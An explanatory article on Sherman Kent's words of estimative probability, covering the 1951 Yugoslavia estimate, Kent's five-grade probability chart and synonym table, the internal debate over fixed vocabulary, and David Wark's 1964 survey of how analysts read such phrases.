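# Sherman Kent's Words of Estimative Probability and the Lists That Followed

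## What a list of probability phrases is meant to do

Words of estimative probability, or probability phrases, are terms such as "unlikely", "probable" and "almost certain" that intelligence analysts use to tell readers how likely something is. The name comes from Sherman Kent's 1964 article *Words of Estimative Probability*. Kent was a Yale historian who ran the office at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) that drafted the US government's most formal intelligence forecasts. But a commander who reads "an attack is likely" must decide whether to act without knowing what probability the writer had in mind. Some writers use "likely" for anything above a 50% chance, while others reserve it for a chance of 80%.

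A difference between what an analyst means by a phrase and what a reader takes it to mean can change a decision. Suppose that dispersing the aircraft at a base costs $20 million, and that an attack would destroy $100 million worth of aircraft if they stayed and none if they were dispersed. Dispersing them is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 20 percent, because at 20 percent the expected loss from leaving them in place (a fifth of $100 million) equals the cost of moving them. If an analyst writes "an attack is unlikely" and means 30 percent, the estimate justifies moving the aircraft. A commander who takes "unlikely" to mean 10 percent will correctly conclude from that figure that they should stay.

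Analysts still use "unlikely" in judgments about war. In March 2026 the *Washington Post* revealed a government intelligence report in which analysts judged that even a large American assault would be "unlikely" to oust Iran's ruling establishment, as Tom Griffin recounts in *Estimating the estimators* (2026). In July officials described a newer assessment, in which analysts thought Iran unlikely to soften its negotiating position under American strikes, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026). In both assessments, "unlikely" could mean one chance in three or one in thirty.

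A list that sets numbers beside the phrases is the usual remedy. Kent proposed one with a particular kind of document in mind.

### The National Intelligence Estimate

A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is the US intelligence agencies' agreed formal judgment on a question of national security, written for senior policymakers. The National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007), the public part of an estimate on Iran's nuclear programme, describes NIEs in its opening pages as the agencies' "most authoritative written judgments". An NIE usually covers the current state of affairs but focuses on how events are likely to develop and what that means for American policy.

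General Walter Bedell Smith started the series soon after he became Director of Central Intelligence in October 1950. *Sherman Kent and the Profession of Intelligence Analysis* (Davis, 2002) describes how Smith was first amazed and then angry to find that nobody had written an estimate before the attack that began the Korean War that summer. No unit could set down the coordinated view of all the agencies, so Smith created the Office of National Estimates, with a board of senior figures over it. He recruited Kent, who later took charge of both and stayed until he retired at the end of 1967.

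Kent (1976), in *The Law and Custom of the National Intelligence Estimate*, explained why the estimates had that name. Smith preferred "estimate" to "report" or "study" because he wanted to stress judgment; the CIA's earlier papers had contained much more narrative and description. "National" meant that the subject was suitable for national policymakers and that the work would draw on every agency's knowledge. The estimate still belonged to the Director. The heads of the other agencies could argue with him but not outvote him, and he could not force them to agree. Those who disagreed put their own view in a footnote.

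Many people work on an estimate before it is approved. Under Smith's 1950 procedure, a committee of agency heads approved the question and the assumptions, the agencies sent in contributions, Kent's office wrote a draft, the agencies commented on it, and the committee settled the final text. The 2007 procedure is much the same. A senior officer of the National Intelligence Council, the successor to Kent's office, circulates terms of reference, one or more analysts write a draft, and agency representatives go through it line by line before the agency heads approve it. The process normally takes at least several months. Griffin describes deep staff cuts in 2026 at the office that houses the Council and the reported departure of several of its senior people. *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA* (Intelligence Online, 2026) reports that the CIA was reluctant to lend the Council analysts in November.

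Drafting by committee makes the trouble with probability phrases worse. Two representatives can both accept "likely" when one thinks 55 percent and the other 85, and a line-by-line review may never reveal the difference because they are comparing wording. A vague phrase is also an easy way to end an argument. John McLaughlin, then the CIA's deputy director, complained to the staff of the 9/11 Commission that negotiation waters down the judgments in estimates, a remark that the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* (2011) repeats.

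Most readers of an estimate took no part in drafting it. The President requested estimates a few times, and members of the National Security Council or its staff often did. Kent reckoned that under Eisenhower perhaps 80 percent or more of NIEs served that staff. Its policy papers often quoted them at length, so a phrase could reach readers without the pages around it. Circulation varied widely. An estimate of December 1952 on overthrowing the Albanian government at first went out in a single copy. A Top Secret estimate of about 1960 went out in 332, of which the White House and the National Security Council together received about 25, the Army 65 and the Air Force 50. Today the approved text goes to the President, senior policymakers and the two intelligence committees of Congress. All these readers need to be told what "probably" means if they are to understand it the same way.

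### Facts and estimates

Some sentences in an intelligence report need no probability phrase. Kent's 1964 article begins with an officer briefing an audience on the results of a photo reconnaissance flight. The officer points to the map and says that there is a new airfield there and that its longest runway is 10,000 feet. This is a report of fact, or as near to one as intelligence work gets, because the aircraft's position was known precisely and the camera recorded what was on the ground.

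The officer then says that it is "almost certainly a military airfield". No photograph shows this directly, but the officer infers it because the only aircraft on the field are military, many of them stand in protected parking bays, and the support area looks like those at known military bases. Kent put the strength of this case at about 90 percent. The statement is estimative, meaning that it is a judgment about something the speaker does not know for certain, and the officer uses "almost certainly" to tell the audience that the case falls short of complete proof. There is still a definite answer, which the people who built the airfield know.

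Finally, the officer says that the terrain would let the other country lengthen the runways, and that it is "possible" they will. A bolder officer might say that sooner or later they "probably" will. This is also an estimative statement, but nobody may know the answer, because the other government may not have decided. The officer can rely only on the logic of the situation. "Possible", as Kent used it here, means only that the extension is neither certain nor out of the question, and it gives no odds. "Probably" commits the officer to a degree of likelihood, lower than the one for the airfield's military purpose.

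The word "could" often means the same as "possible". In August 2026 CBS News's *U.S. intelligence agencies warn Putin could test NATO by authorizing provocative actions* reported assessments that Russia could be increasingly willing to authorise provocations on NATO territory. A reader learns that the agencies take the matter seriously, but not how likely they think it is.

Kent thought that the most important passages of intelligence writing contain far more estimates than statements of fact, because governments guard most closely what other governments most want to know. Readers therefore most need help with the sentences the writer is least sure of, and the writer should clearly separate knowledge from judgment. In 2007 the National Intelligence Council warned that its judgments "are not facts, proof, or knowledge".

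### Degrees of belief, odds and percentages

The 90 percent that Kent attached to the airfield is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a person holds that a statement is true, given the evidence in hand. It differs somewhat from a percentage for dice, because anyone can roll a die a thousand times and count the sixes, but this airfield is a single case that is either military or not. Zero means certainty that the statement is false, 100 percent means certainty that it is true, and 50 percent means no leaning either way. Two analysts can hold different degrees of belief about the same airfield without either having made a mistake if, for example, one of them has also seen plans for a passenger terminal.

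One way to explain what a probability means is with a bet. Someone who is 90 percent sure that the airfield is military should think it fair to risk $9 for the chance of winning $1. Such a bet wins $1 nine times in ten and loses $9 the other time, so on average it breaks even. Another way is to look at many judgments together. If an analyst gives a 90 percent probability to each of a hundred separate statements, about ninety of them should turn out true. A single miss doesn't prove an estimate wrong, since an event with a 75 percent chance fails to happen a quarter of the time.

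Kent's colleagues learned in the 1950s how hard that check is when judgments are in words. The agency heads wanted to know how good their estimates had been, and for almost three years Kent's office went back over more than a hundred of them. The reviewers had some success with quantities, such as economic growth or the date when a new weapon would enter service. They did badly with less tangible subjects. Often they still did not know what had happened, and Kent recalled that they also found it hard to give "a crisp meaning" to what they themselves had written. The agency heads let the exercise lapse in 1958. A fixed vocabulary would have made it clearer what the reviewers were supposed to be checking, though it would not have uncovered the missing facts.

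Kent liked to talk in odds. Davis reports that one of his deputies, R. Jack Smith, complained that all the 2-to-1 chances were turning the office into "the biggest bookie shop in town", and that Kent replied, with an expletive, that he would rather be a bookie than a poet. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. The probability of the event is the number on its side divided by the sum of the two numbers. Odds of 3 to 1 on mean 3 divided by 4, or 75 percent. Odds of 20 to 80 mean 20 divided by 100, or 20 percent, which a bookmaker would call 4 to 1 against.

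Whether odds are for or against an event matters as much as the numbers. Kent told readers that "unlikely" meant odds of about three to one against, or a 25 percent chance that the event would happen. Leaving out "against" would change that to a 75 percent chance.

A percentage doesn't show how good the evidence behind it is. Someone may put the chance of a fair coin landing heads at 50 percent, knowing all there is to know about the coin, and put a foreign leader's decision at 50 percent while knowing almost nothing about it. NIEs therefore include a separate confidence level of high, moderate or low. In 2007 the Council assessed "with low confidence that Iran probably has imported" some fissile material usable in weapons. "Probably" gives the likelihood, which is all that a list of probability phrases covers, and "low confidence" means the information behind the judgment is thin or questionable.

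### Scales and survey lists

The term "list of probability phrases" covers two quite different things. Both pair words with numbers, so they look similar and are often confused in later accounts.

A scale defines what each phrase is to mean, usually as a range of percentages, or band, whether or not people already understand it that way. Whoever issues the scale is telling a group of writers which phrase to use when they judge a chance to fall within a given band. A survey list sets no such rule. Researchers ask people what number each phrase suggests and record the answers. A scale is like a traffic law under which night begins thirty minutes after sunset, while a survey list is like a poll asking drivers when they think night begins.

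It is a mistake to treat a survey result as a rule, or to cite a scale as evidence of how people talk. Suppose twenty people say what "unlikely" means to them, their answers run from 5 to 40 percent, and the middle answer is 20. If somebody then copies "unlikely = 20 percent" into a chart, the chart leaves out the spread of the answers, which was the most useful thing the researchers found, and looks like a rule that nobody made. Now suppose a scale gives "unlikely" a band of 20 to 40 percent and most people in a survey say 10. The survey suggests that readers who have never seen the scale will misunderstand reports that follow it, but it does not prove the scale wrong, because the scale was never a claim about ordinary usage.

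Scales and survey lists also need to be built differently. A scale should have few phrases and bands that do not overlap, so that a writer with a 60 percent judgment does not have to choose among three permitted words. A survey list can include as many near-synonyms as respondents have patience for, and if the answers for "probable" and "likely" overlap almost completely, that is a finding. The useful questions about a scale are whether writers keep to it and whether readers have it in front of them. For a survey list, they are who answered, how many people answered, and whether they saw each phrase alone or in a sentence about something that mattered to them.

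Kent's article charts a scale of five graded bands between certainty and impossibility and gives synonyms in a separate table. It does not contain the list of sixteen phrases that many people credit to him. That list dates from 1977, when it was used as a survey list in a report of an experiment on NATO officers.

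## Kent's chart and synonym table, 1951 to 1964

Kent began work on his list after readers misunderstood a phrase in one of his office's estimates. Early in 1951, American intelligence agencies were trying to judge whether the Soviet Union would have Yugoslavia invaded that year. Yugoslavia's communist leader, Tito, had broken with Moscow about three years earlier. The four neighbouring countries under Soviet control (Bulgaria, Romania, Hungary and Albania, which the agencies called the Satellites) were building up their armies.

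Western governments had a practical reason to ask how likely an attack on Yugoslavia was, because the answer partly determined how quickly they should send weapons. In a draft of the CIA's *NIE-29* dated 13 February 1951, analysts estimated that Yugoslavia's army could hold out against the Satellites for about three months, but could defend itself successfully if substantial Western arms started to arrive several months before an attack. By May, according to the CIA background paper *Yugoslavia*, American, British and French officials were discussing economic aid for Yugoslavia in London and military supplies in Washington.

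### "A serious possibility"

The drafters changed the key phrase several times. On 13 February they wrote that the possibility of an attack "cannot be overlooked". In the CIA's *NIE-29* (1951), as revised a week later, an attack "must be considered a serious possibility". The CIA's *NIE-29 Yugoslavia Suggested Revision, Conclusions* (1951), dated 2 March, changed this to "a real possibility". The agencies restored "serious" in the estimate they issued on 20 March. These drafts don't show whether anybody thought "real" was stronger or weaker than "serious".

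In the final paragraph of the conclusions, the drafters admitted that they could not tell whether the Kremlin had decided to attack. Soviet leaders might think that the Satellites could win without bringing in the West. They might expect Western help to make the attack costly and raise the risk of a general war, or they might be ready for a general war anyway. The drafters could not determine which course Moscow was likely to take. But they believed that the scale of Satellite military and propaganda preparations made an attack in 1951 "a serious possibility", wording that readers could take to mean almost any probability.

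A few days later, Kent talked informally with the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, whose members Kent thought were probably the estimate's most important readers. The chairman asked what odds the estimators had had in mind. Kent said his own were around 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then put the same question to the other members of the Board of National Estimates, the panel that had worked over the draft. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20.

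The chairman had misread a phrase, but Kent was more troubled by the hidden disagreement among the Board's own members. One member might put the chance of an attack on Yugoslavia at 20 percent and another at 80, and the wording had kept them from noticing the difference. The estimate was the twenty-ninth since General Smith had set up the office, and Kent wondered whether the Board had spent five months agreeing on sentences with no real agreement behind them. In the 1964 text, the members had failed to communicate with each other as well as with their audience. *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* (Kent, 1994), the CIA's collected edition of his essays, omits a few words from this passage, leaving only the failure to communicate with the audience.

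Kent published the story thirteen years later and gave only the two extreme answers, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But even if the true spread was half as wide, say from 35 to 65 percent, some members still thought an attack was more likely than not while others thought it was less likely than not.

The Board's meetings may have helped to hide the difference. Kent's *The First Year of the Office of National Estimates* describes how William Langer, the Harvard historian who chaired the Board, once abruptly overruled several members on a point of substance. One of them, Maxwell Foster, went to Langer's office with Kent to protest that the Board was a committee of equals. Langer answered that General Smith held him personally responsible for the content of the estimates. Kent also suspected that a retired admiral on the Board deliberately avoided any controversy with its leading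 scholars. Members who avoid controversy can easily let a wording pass that each of them reads differently.

The agencies used "serious possibility" again in May, in the CIA's *Review of the Conclusions of NIE-29* (1951). The review listed twelve developments since March, including new jet aircraft, Bulgarian units moving towards the Yugoslav border, and food shortages that suggested stockpiling. The agencies decided that these did not warrant the conclusion that an attack would come in 1951, but that they gave "added emphasis" to the earlier finding. The Intelligence Advisory Committee's *IAC Minutes 3 May 1951* (1951) show that Kent, who by his own account had known of the problem for weeks, was in the room when the agency heads approved the paper. Readers still could not tell whether the danger had grown, because "added emphasis" could mean a rise from 30 percent to 50, or the same 30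 percent with better evidence.

No invasion came, though a single outcome could not show which members were right.

### The rule on "possible"

Foster was the one colleague Kent could count on to share his worry. He had gradually given up practising law in Boston for semantics, the study of meaning. During the war he had worked with the critic I. A. Richards on putting US Navy manuals into Basic English, a simplified form of the language, so that Chinese naval officers could use them. Kent recalled that Foster knew little about the subjects of the estimates, which Kent considered a strength.

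The two of them concluded that the drafters had made the general mistake of not separating matters on which they could quote odds from matters on which they could not, and the specific mistake of putting an adjective in front of "possibility".

Kent and Foster divided the subject matter of an estimate into the certain, the impossible and the possible. Estimators state certainties, such as Stalin's being in charge of the Soviet Union, as fact or take them for granted. They don't mention impossibilities, such as Yugoslavia cracking off along its borders and disappearing. Everything else is possible, and for some of it the evidence is good enough to support odds. In Kent's example of a ten-horse race, any horse could win, even the one with three legs, but anybody at the track can see that the odds against that one are overwhelming.

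Intelligence officers often lack the evidence to estimate the odds of an event, and can say only that it is neither certain nor impossible. Kent advised them to write in such cases that it is "possible", without qualifying the word. Readers would then understand that something important might happen, that nobody could say how likely it was, and that they should consider planning for it. He warned that this would fail if estimators wearied readers by using "possible" too often for trivial matters.

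Because of this special use, Kent held that estimators must never modify "possible" or its relatives, as in "just possible", "barely possible" or "a distinct possibility". A modifier turns the word into a statement of odds without giving the odds. In a footnote he traced the confusion to two ordinary meanings of the word. Dictionaries usually list the statisticians' sense first, which is any probability above zero. In conversation the word often means a fairly low probability, below 40 or 30 or 20 percent, as in the series "certain, probable, possible". Kent did not like "remotely possible" for chances under 5 percent, but he thought its meaning clear. The serious trouble came from modifiers such as "serious", "great" and "highly", which raise the probability by an unknown amount. Someone who starts at 20 percent and adds a little for "serious" arrives at perhaps 30, while someone who saves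 the word for grave dangers may arrive at 65, as Kent had.

The same rule covered the verbs. An estimator could write "may" or "could" but never "may well" or "could well", and should avoid doubling up, as in "it might be possible for them to". "Could" was also ambiguous, since "the Soviets could develop such a radar" may mean only that they have the ability. Kent noted that this use was not identical to "could" as a statement of possibility, but he accepted both.

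The rule can mislead readers who know only the conversational sense of "possible". They will take the bare word to mean "rather unlikely", a judgment the estimator declined to make. Odds may also never be truly unavailable. If a probability is a degree of belief, anybody can ask the estimator what bet he would accept, and "no odds" may mean only that he would rather not say. Kent answered that some evidence is too thin to justify a number. Yet Davis reports that Kent considered it meaningless to judge that something "may" or "could" happen, since that covered any chance above 0 and below 100 percent. The two positions are compatible only if estimators use the bare word rarely and for important things, as Kent asked.

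By convention, estimators could not write that something was impossible to estimate. Kent described the sort of customer who wants the number, type and performance of China's long-range missiles several years ahead, says that nobody expects perfect accuracy, and then threatens to ask people who know far less. Estimators sometimes answered such requests with a chain of "ifs", and sometimes called the product "intelligence assumptions for planning" instead of an estimate. Once they had to set out how a country might divide a stockpile of fissile material among weapons, when hardly anyone had yet imagined the stockpile and the weapons did not yet exist. They overprinted their tables in red with a warning never to use them without the cautionary text.

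### From eleven phrases to five grades

Kent and Foster wanted a chart covering everything on which an estimator could give odds. They started by choosing eleven words or phrases that seemed to express different degrees of probability, then attached a number to each. They saw at once that this was backwards. Eleven grades spread evenly from 0 to 100 would be ten points apart, and intelligence evidence seldom justifies a choice between 60 percent and 70. Kent added that even when an estimator could defend such an exact figure, the matching phrase could not convey that precision to the reader.

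They tried again with only five grades, choosing the numbers first and then the words. Kent gave each grade a central figure and a "give or take" margin. Subtracting and adding the margin gives the bands in the last column.

| Phrase | Central figure | Margin | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 100% | none | 100% |
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 | 63–87% |
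| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 | 2–12% |
| Impossibility | 0% | none | 0% |

Kent wrote "The General Area of Possibility" beside the five middle grades. An event in any of them is possible, but he reserved the word "possible" without a modifier for events that an estimator cannot place in any one grade.

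If the Board had applied the chart to Yugoslavia, the member at 20 percent would have had to propose "probably not", while Kent at 65 and the member at 80 would both have proposed "probable". Neither side could have accepted the other's phrase without changing its mind, so the Board would have had to settle the disagreement or report it.

But the bands overlap in some places and leave gaps in others. An 87 percent chance is both "probable" and "almost certain", and a 40 percent chance is both "about even" and "probably not". No phrase covers a 61 percent chance. That gap is only three points wide and matters little, since Kent's margins were approximate. The gap between 12 and 20 percent is harder to excuse, because moderate chances of very bad events are a large part of what governments want to hear about. An estimator who puts the chance of a surprise attack at 15 percent can choose "probably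 not", which suggests at least 20 percent, or "almost certainly not", which suggests at most 12.

The grades below 50 percent are also not mirror images of those above it. An event that is "probable" has a 63 to 87 percent chance of happening, and so a 13 to 37 percent chance of not happening, but Kent's band for "probably not" runs from 20 to 40 percent. The difference can change the meaning of a single sentence, such as "There will probably be no attack". A reader who applies "probably" to the absence of an attack gets a 13 to 37 percent chance of attack, while a reader who looks up "probably not" gets 20 to 40 percent. An estimator who meant 15 percent could defend the sentence only on the first reading.

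Kent accepted "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", which the chart puts at 30 percent. But in a note to readers that went with the chart, he gave the odds for "unlikely" as three to one against, or 25 percent. He did not explain the difference, though 25 is what remains when the chart's 75 percent for "probable" is subtracted from 100. In his example, if the estimators wrote that Castro was unlikely to try to shoot down a U-2, an American reconnaissance plane, they meant that there was around a 25 percent chance of an attempt. If they were "almost certain" that he would not, there was still an appreciable chance, which Kent put at 5 percent or less. The chart gives 7 percent for this, and allows for as much as 12.

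These errors are a few points in a scheme that Kent described as rough, and the Board members had been 60 points apart. The errors would matter to somebody who used the edges of the bands to mark estimates right or wrong, but the chart was good enough for the Board to find out whether its members agreed.

### The synonym table

Five phrases were too few for writing readable prose. Kent granted that limiting every estimate to them would have put "intolerable restraints" on the writers and been impossible to enforce. The estimators had recognised a number of synonyms from the start, and he listed them in a separate table.

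The CIA has published conflicting versions of this table. The version posted on its website in 2007 has no entry for "almost certainly not". The 1994 edition has one, but the printer placed "improbable" and "unlikely" level with the 50–50 group. An earlier web version, saved in 2004, lacks those two words and most of the synonyms for "possible". It also has "likely" in a footnote where Kent wrote "unlikely", which reverses his meaning. Kent's note to readers puts "unlikely" at three to one against, so it does not belong in the 50–50 group. The list below combines the versions, with the synonyms in each group in alphabetical order.

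| Grade | Synonyms Kent accepted |
|---|---|
| Possible (no odds) | conceivable; could; may; might; perhaps |
| Almost certain | all but certain; highly likely; highly probable; odds (or chances) overwhelming; virtually certain |
| Probable | likely; we believe; we estimate |
| 50–50 | chances a little better (or less) than even; chances about even |
| Probably not | doubtful; improbable; unlikely; we believe that … not; we doubt; we estimate that … not |
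| Almost certainly not | almost impossible; highly doubtful; some slight chance; virtually impossible |

This list grew one phrase at a time. "We believe" came in early, and Kent remembered General Smith as its source. "We estimate" came a little later, and "we doubt" only in the few years before 1964. In the CIA (1964) typescript of the article, dated 3 August, Kent described "we think", "we anticipate", "we expect" and "we judge" as partway to acceptance. By the time the article appeared, he had moved "we anticipate" to a footnote and said he hoped it would drop out of use. He could insist on rules while his staff were drafting, but the Director presided over the final meeting, and Kent asked who was going to tell a General Smith that the revision he had just written was not permissible.

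In another footnote, Kent worked through a problem with verbs such as "believe." If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75 percent, then "we believe it likely that they will attack," taken literally, means the writer is 75 percent sure that the attack has a 75 percent chance. Multiplying gives 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, or about 56 percent. Those are odds of 9 to 7, compared with 3 to 1 for "likely" alone. On the chart, adding "we believe" would lower the judgment a whole grade, from "probable" to "chances about even."

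Multiplying gives only the lowest probability consistent with the sentence. It leaves out the 25 percent of cases in which the writer is wrong to call the attack likely, and an attack might still come in some of those. If it came in half of them, the total would be 0.5625 + 0.25 × 0.5, or about 69 percent. Kent called the multiplication ridiculous, because writers who say "we believe it likely" almost never intend to change the odds. They find a bare "It is likely" too confident and want to soften it. He would have ruled that "likely" alone sets the odds, whatever verb introduces it.

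Under that ruling, "we believe" means 75 percent when used alone but adds nothing before another probability phrase. A reader has to know this to make sense of an estimate, and the Yugoslav paragraph shows how hard that could be. The agencies wrote "we believe" that preparations indicated an attack should be considered a "serious possibility". Under Kent's later rules, "we believe" drops out and "serious possibility" is forbidden, so the sentence gives no odds.

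Another footnote concerns the phrases for "probably not", which have a weakness that changing the numbers would not fix. An estimator who thinks there is a 30 percent chance of something dangerous may want to stress how serious that is, but the chart prescribes "improbable" or "unlikely". Kent admitted that either word would probably convey a much more negative attitude than the writer intended. "Unlikely" and "a 30 percent chance" can describe the same odds, but "unlikely" draws attention to the event's not happening. This property of a phrase is called its directionality. Kent said only that there were many ways around the problem and that they took a few more words. A writer could put "an attack is unlikely, but there is about a 30 percent chance of one", which works because it includes the number.

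The synonyms also had to compete with other official vocabularies. Kent thought that his own side of the argument, the people who liked numbers, was in disarray. Attachés and other reporting officers graded the content of their reports from 1 to 6. A grade of 3 meant "possibly true", midway between confirmed and probably false. A research project that sorted military units by how likely they were to exist called its top group "firm", which the researchers, when questioned, said meant about 90 to 95 percent. Photointerpreters used "suspect" when the evidence was too weak to assign a function with any certainty, "possible" when one function was more likely than the others considered, and "probable" when the evidence for one function was strong and the others looked quite doubtful.

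Kent matched the photointerpreters' terms to his own. Their "suspect" was his "possible", their "possible" was his "probable", and their "probable" was his "almost certain". The airfield with military aircraft in protected bays would be "almost certainly" military in a National Intelligence Estimate and only "probably" military in a photointerpreter's report, although both writers judged the evidence equally strong. Each vocabulary made sense to its own users, but someone who read both reports would conclude that the analysts disagreed.

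### The poets and the mathematicians

Kent's firmest opponents inside the office objected to fixing the meanings of such words at all. He called them the "poets" and his own side the "mathematicians", and he admitted that "poets" carried some disapproval. Their argument survives mainly in his account, where he states it at some length.

The poets thought that a writer on speculative human affairs could communicate only in the broadest sense. One told Kent that his comparison with mathematics was phony and that he was really like the sociologists, who use artificial definitions to give language "a bogus precision". The same colleague stressed the importance of rhetoric and asked Kent to relax the rules occasionally, so that writers could use "just possible", "may well" and "doubtless" as people use them in conversation.

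Kent offered an example on the poets' behalf. An analyst writes that Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, "may well" have had a certain idea in the back of his mind, or that it is "distinctly possible" that somebody had just primed him. Without "well" and "distinctly", the reader can't tell that the analyst was leaning towards the idea. No phrase on the chart would work instead, and "probably" would look silly because everybody knows the analyst has no evidence to support it. Cutting the sentence would leave the reader with less information. When Kent accused the poets of fudging, they invited him to write something that didn't fudge.

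Kent answered that the flavour they wanted to keep was that of odds. "May well" hints at a likelihood that the writer is unwilling to state. Kent saw the same evasion in much of the office's prose. Writers used "apparently" and "seems" without identifying who held the impression, and they usually used "suggests" and "indicates" without explaining what the evidence was or how much weight it deserved. He considered the unmodified "reportedly" the worst, because intelligence officers see scores of reports a day and know that some are almost certainly true and others almost certainly nonsense. He also thought "the Soviets probably fear that the move will cause trouble" was an evasive way of writing that the Soviets probably estimate that the move would work out badly for them. Kent suspected that writers liked such words because the words distanced them from their estimates.

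The poets had a better case on the Khrushchev sentence than Kent allowed. In his own footnote about the 30 percent danger, Kent concedes that the chart has no good phrase for a substantial but less than even chance that the writer wants the reader to take seriously. "May well" is the ordinary English for that. It is vague enough that one reader may take it to mean 30 percent and another 60, but banning it leaves a gap. Kent's alternative, to use a few more words, fills the gap only if those words include the odds.

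He did concede another of their points, that there are probably as many poets among readers as among writers, and that these readers will be numb to a careful writer's distinctions. An estimator who aims only at a general impression may succeed, while one who struggles to be precise may not. Kent wrote that he saw the truth in this, was not reconciled to it and deplored it. He had no experiments to show whether readers do in fact ignore a scale. The point also doesn't excuse the Board's failure in 1951, because its members were few, were writers themselves, and could have learned one vocabulary. Kent's scale could have shown them that they disagreed even if no policymaker ever looked at it.

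One of the poets who complained was R. Jack Smith, the deputy who had compared the office to a bookie shop. According to Davis, Smith preferred phrases such as "good chance", "real possibility" and "strong likelihood", which Kent thought more colourful than meaningful. Kent preferred bookies to poets because he thought American officials all understood the odds people quote on sports teams. The draft of 2 March 1951 also used "real possibility". Davis gives no date for the exchange, and he lists the choice between standard language and creative expression among the problems Kent knew he was leaving unresolved.

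The CIA's historians later leaned towards the poets. In his introduction to the 1994 edition, Donald Steury called the vocabulary "charmingly useless", though he thought the rest of the article a cogent plea for clear expression. The headnote to the article describes Kent as trying to quantify "essentially qualitative judgments". The Yugoslav episode is some evidence against that description, because every member of the Board seems to have had a figure to give when Kent asked for their odds.

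### The chart's fate by 1964

Kent and Foster had copies of the chart made and discussed it with people in the other agencies. Some thought very highly of it. CIA officers lecturing at the war colleges sometimes showed it on a slide, and a few copies hung on the walls of estimates offices. Enthusiasts wanted it printed as a glossary on the inside back cover of every NIE. Others, including some fairly important people whose work depended on such judgments, never bothered to learn what it was about. Many looked at it and laughed, and others understood it and attacked it on semantic grounds.

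Foster resigned in June 1951, after six months on the Board, and Kent lost his only solid ally. Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary and on printing the chart in the estimates, partly because a version with all the synonyms would have been too big for the page and would have needed constant changes. Instead he pestered his colleagues one at a time and won some converts. He called this a "guerrilla strategy" and came to think that nothing else could have worked, although as head of the office from 1952 he was better placed than most to press his case.

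Outsiders could see the chart before they could read Kent's explanation of it. Washington Platt, a retired general who had worked in intelligence, put a version on the inside cover of his 1957 book, *Strategic Intelligence Production*, and again in the text. Kent found Platt's chart slightly different from his own but faithful to his principles. However, the synonyms Platt listed on the two pages after it differed widely from the ones Kent accepted. A year later, Harry Ransom's *Central Intelligence and National Security* included a version of the Yugoslav story that Kent described as bob-tailed and somewhat garbled.

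Kent probably would not have written the article if David Wark, who was surveying how people in the agencies understood such phrases, had not consulted him. It appeared in the autumn of 1964 in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's professional journal, marked Confidential, and the CIA cleared it for public release only in September 1993. Kent wrote that it was his first serious and systematic attempt in almost fourteen years to get the message across. He asked NIE writers to find the most important judgment in each estimate, think about it in terms of odds, and pick a phrase from one of the five grades, but he no longer asked for an official glossary.

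By then no authority had ordered anyone to use the chart, and Marchio (2014), in *If the Weatherman Can*, found that unquantified words such as "probable" and "unlikely" remained the norm in the decade after the article. Kent recalled that military officers were the most willing to use his vocabulary. He said that when General Daniel Graham, who had served under him, later reorganised the estimates work of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the agency printed Kent's table inside the cover of its estimates and kept rigorously to the wording. The American agencies as a whole adopted an official scale only after 2004.

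## David Wark's survey of 1964 and the academic surveys after it

Kent had matched phrases to odds by judgment, without checking what readers understood. Wark tried to find out with a survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, which the CIA's journal printed beside Kent's article in 1964. He collected answers from 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. The analysts worked in the State Department's intelligence bureau, the estimates office of the Defense Intelligence Agency and five offices of the CIA. The policy officers, who filled in a shorter form, served on staffs in the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon.

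Wark wanted to turn a survey list into a scale. He reasoned that if two-thirds of writers and readers take "probably" to mean 6 to 8 chances in 10, that range is a more useful definition than a string of other probability words. Context could still shift the meaning, but only within limits, and the ranges could be revised as usage changed.

### How Wark tested for agreement

The form had three parts. In the first, respondents saw 41 expressions without context and marked the odds each one conveyed, from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, or "Not Applicable". The second contained 17 sentences from documents by six intelligence offices. Wark changed the names of people and countries so that opinions about real places would not affect the answers. The third covered nine expressions of size or time, such as "several" and "next few years".

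An expression passed if at least 70 percent of respondents gave an answer within 10 points of the most common one. For "possibly" the most common answer was 50, and it failed because 53 percent of the analysts and 51 percent of the policy officers answered between 40 and 60. For "probably" the most common answer among analysts was 75, and 90 percent of them answered within 10 points of it. The form did not offer 75, but respondents could mark several neighbouring figures, and Wark recorded the average. The answers of 75 presumably came from analysts who marked both 70 and 80.

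If respondents answered at random, about 27 percent would choose one of any three neighbouring figures out of eleven, so the 70 percent threshold is well above chance. It is still a lenient standard for a word in a warning, because an expression can pass even if three in ten readers take it to mean something else. An expression also failed if 20 percent or more of respondents marked "Not Applicable".

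Wark sorted the 41 expressions into four categories. Three reached 90 percent agreement (A), and thirteen reached between 70 and 89 percent (B). The other 25 fell below 70 percent. For seventeen of these, most respondents were willing to give a number (C), and for eight, at least a fifth refused (D). His printed table has 18 in category C and seven in D. The difference may be due to "serious possibility", which he put in C in the table and in D in a list of graphs.

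The sixteen that passed are below, with the commonest answers and the range that Wark proposed for each.

| Expression | Analysts' commonest answer | Policy officers' commonest answer | Analysts within 10 points | Proposed range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are | 100 | 100 | 96% | 90–100 |
| Will | 100 | 100 | 91% | 90–100 |
| Almost certainly | 90 | 90 | 99% | 80–100 |
| Undoubtedly | 100 | 90 | 81% | 80–100 |
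| Highly likely | 90 | 80 | 80% | 75–95 |
| Highly probable | 90 | 85 | 83% | 75–95 |
| Probably will | 80 | not asked | 85% | 70–90 |
| Probably | 75 | 70 | 90% | 60–80 |
| Likely | 70 | not asked | 83% | 60–80 |
| Good chance | 70 | 70 | 81% | 60–80 |
| Seems likely | 70 | not asked | 80% | 60–80 |
| Better than even chance | 60 | 60 | 78% | 50–70 |
| May | 50 | not asked | 73% | 40–60 |
| Probably not | 20 | 20 | 85% | 10–30 |
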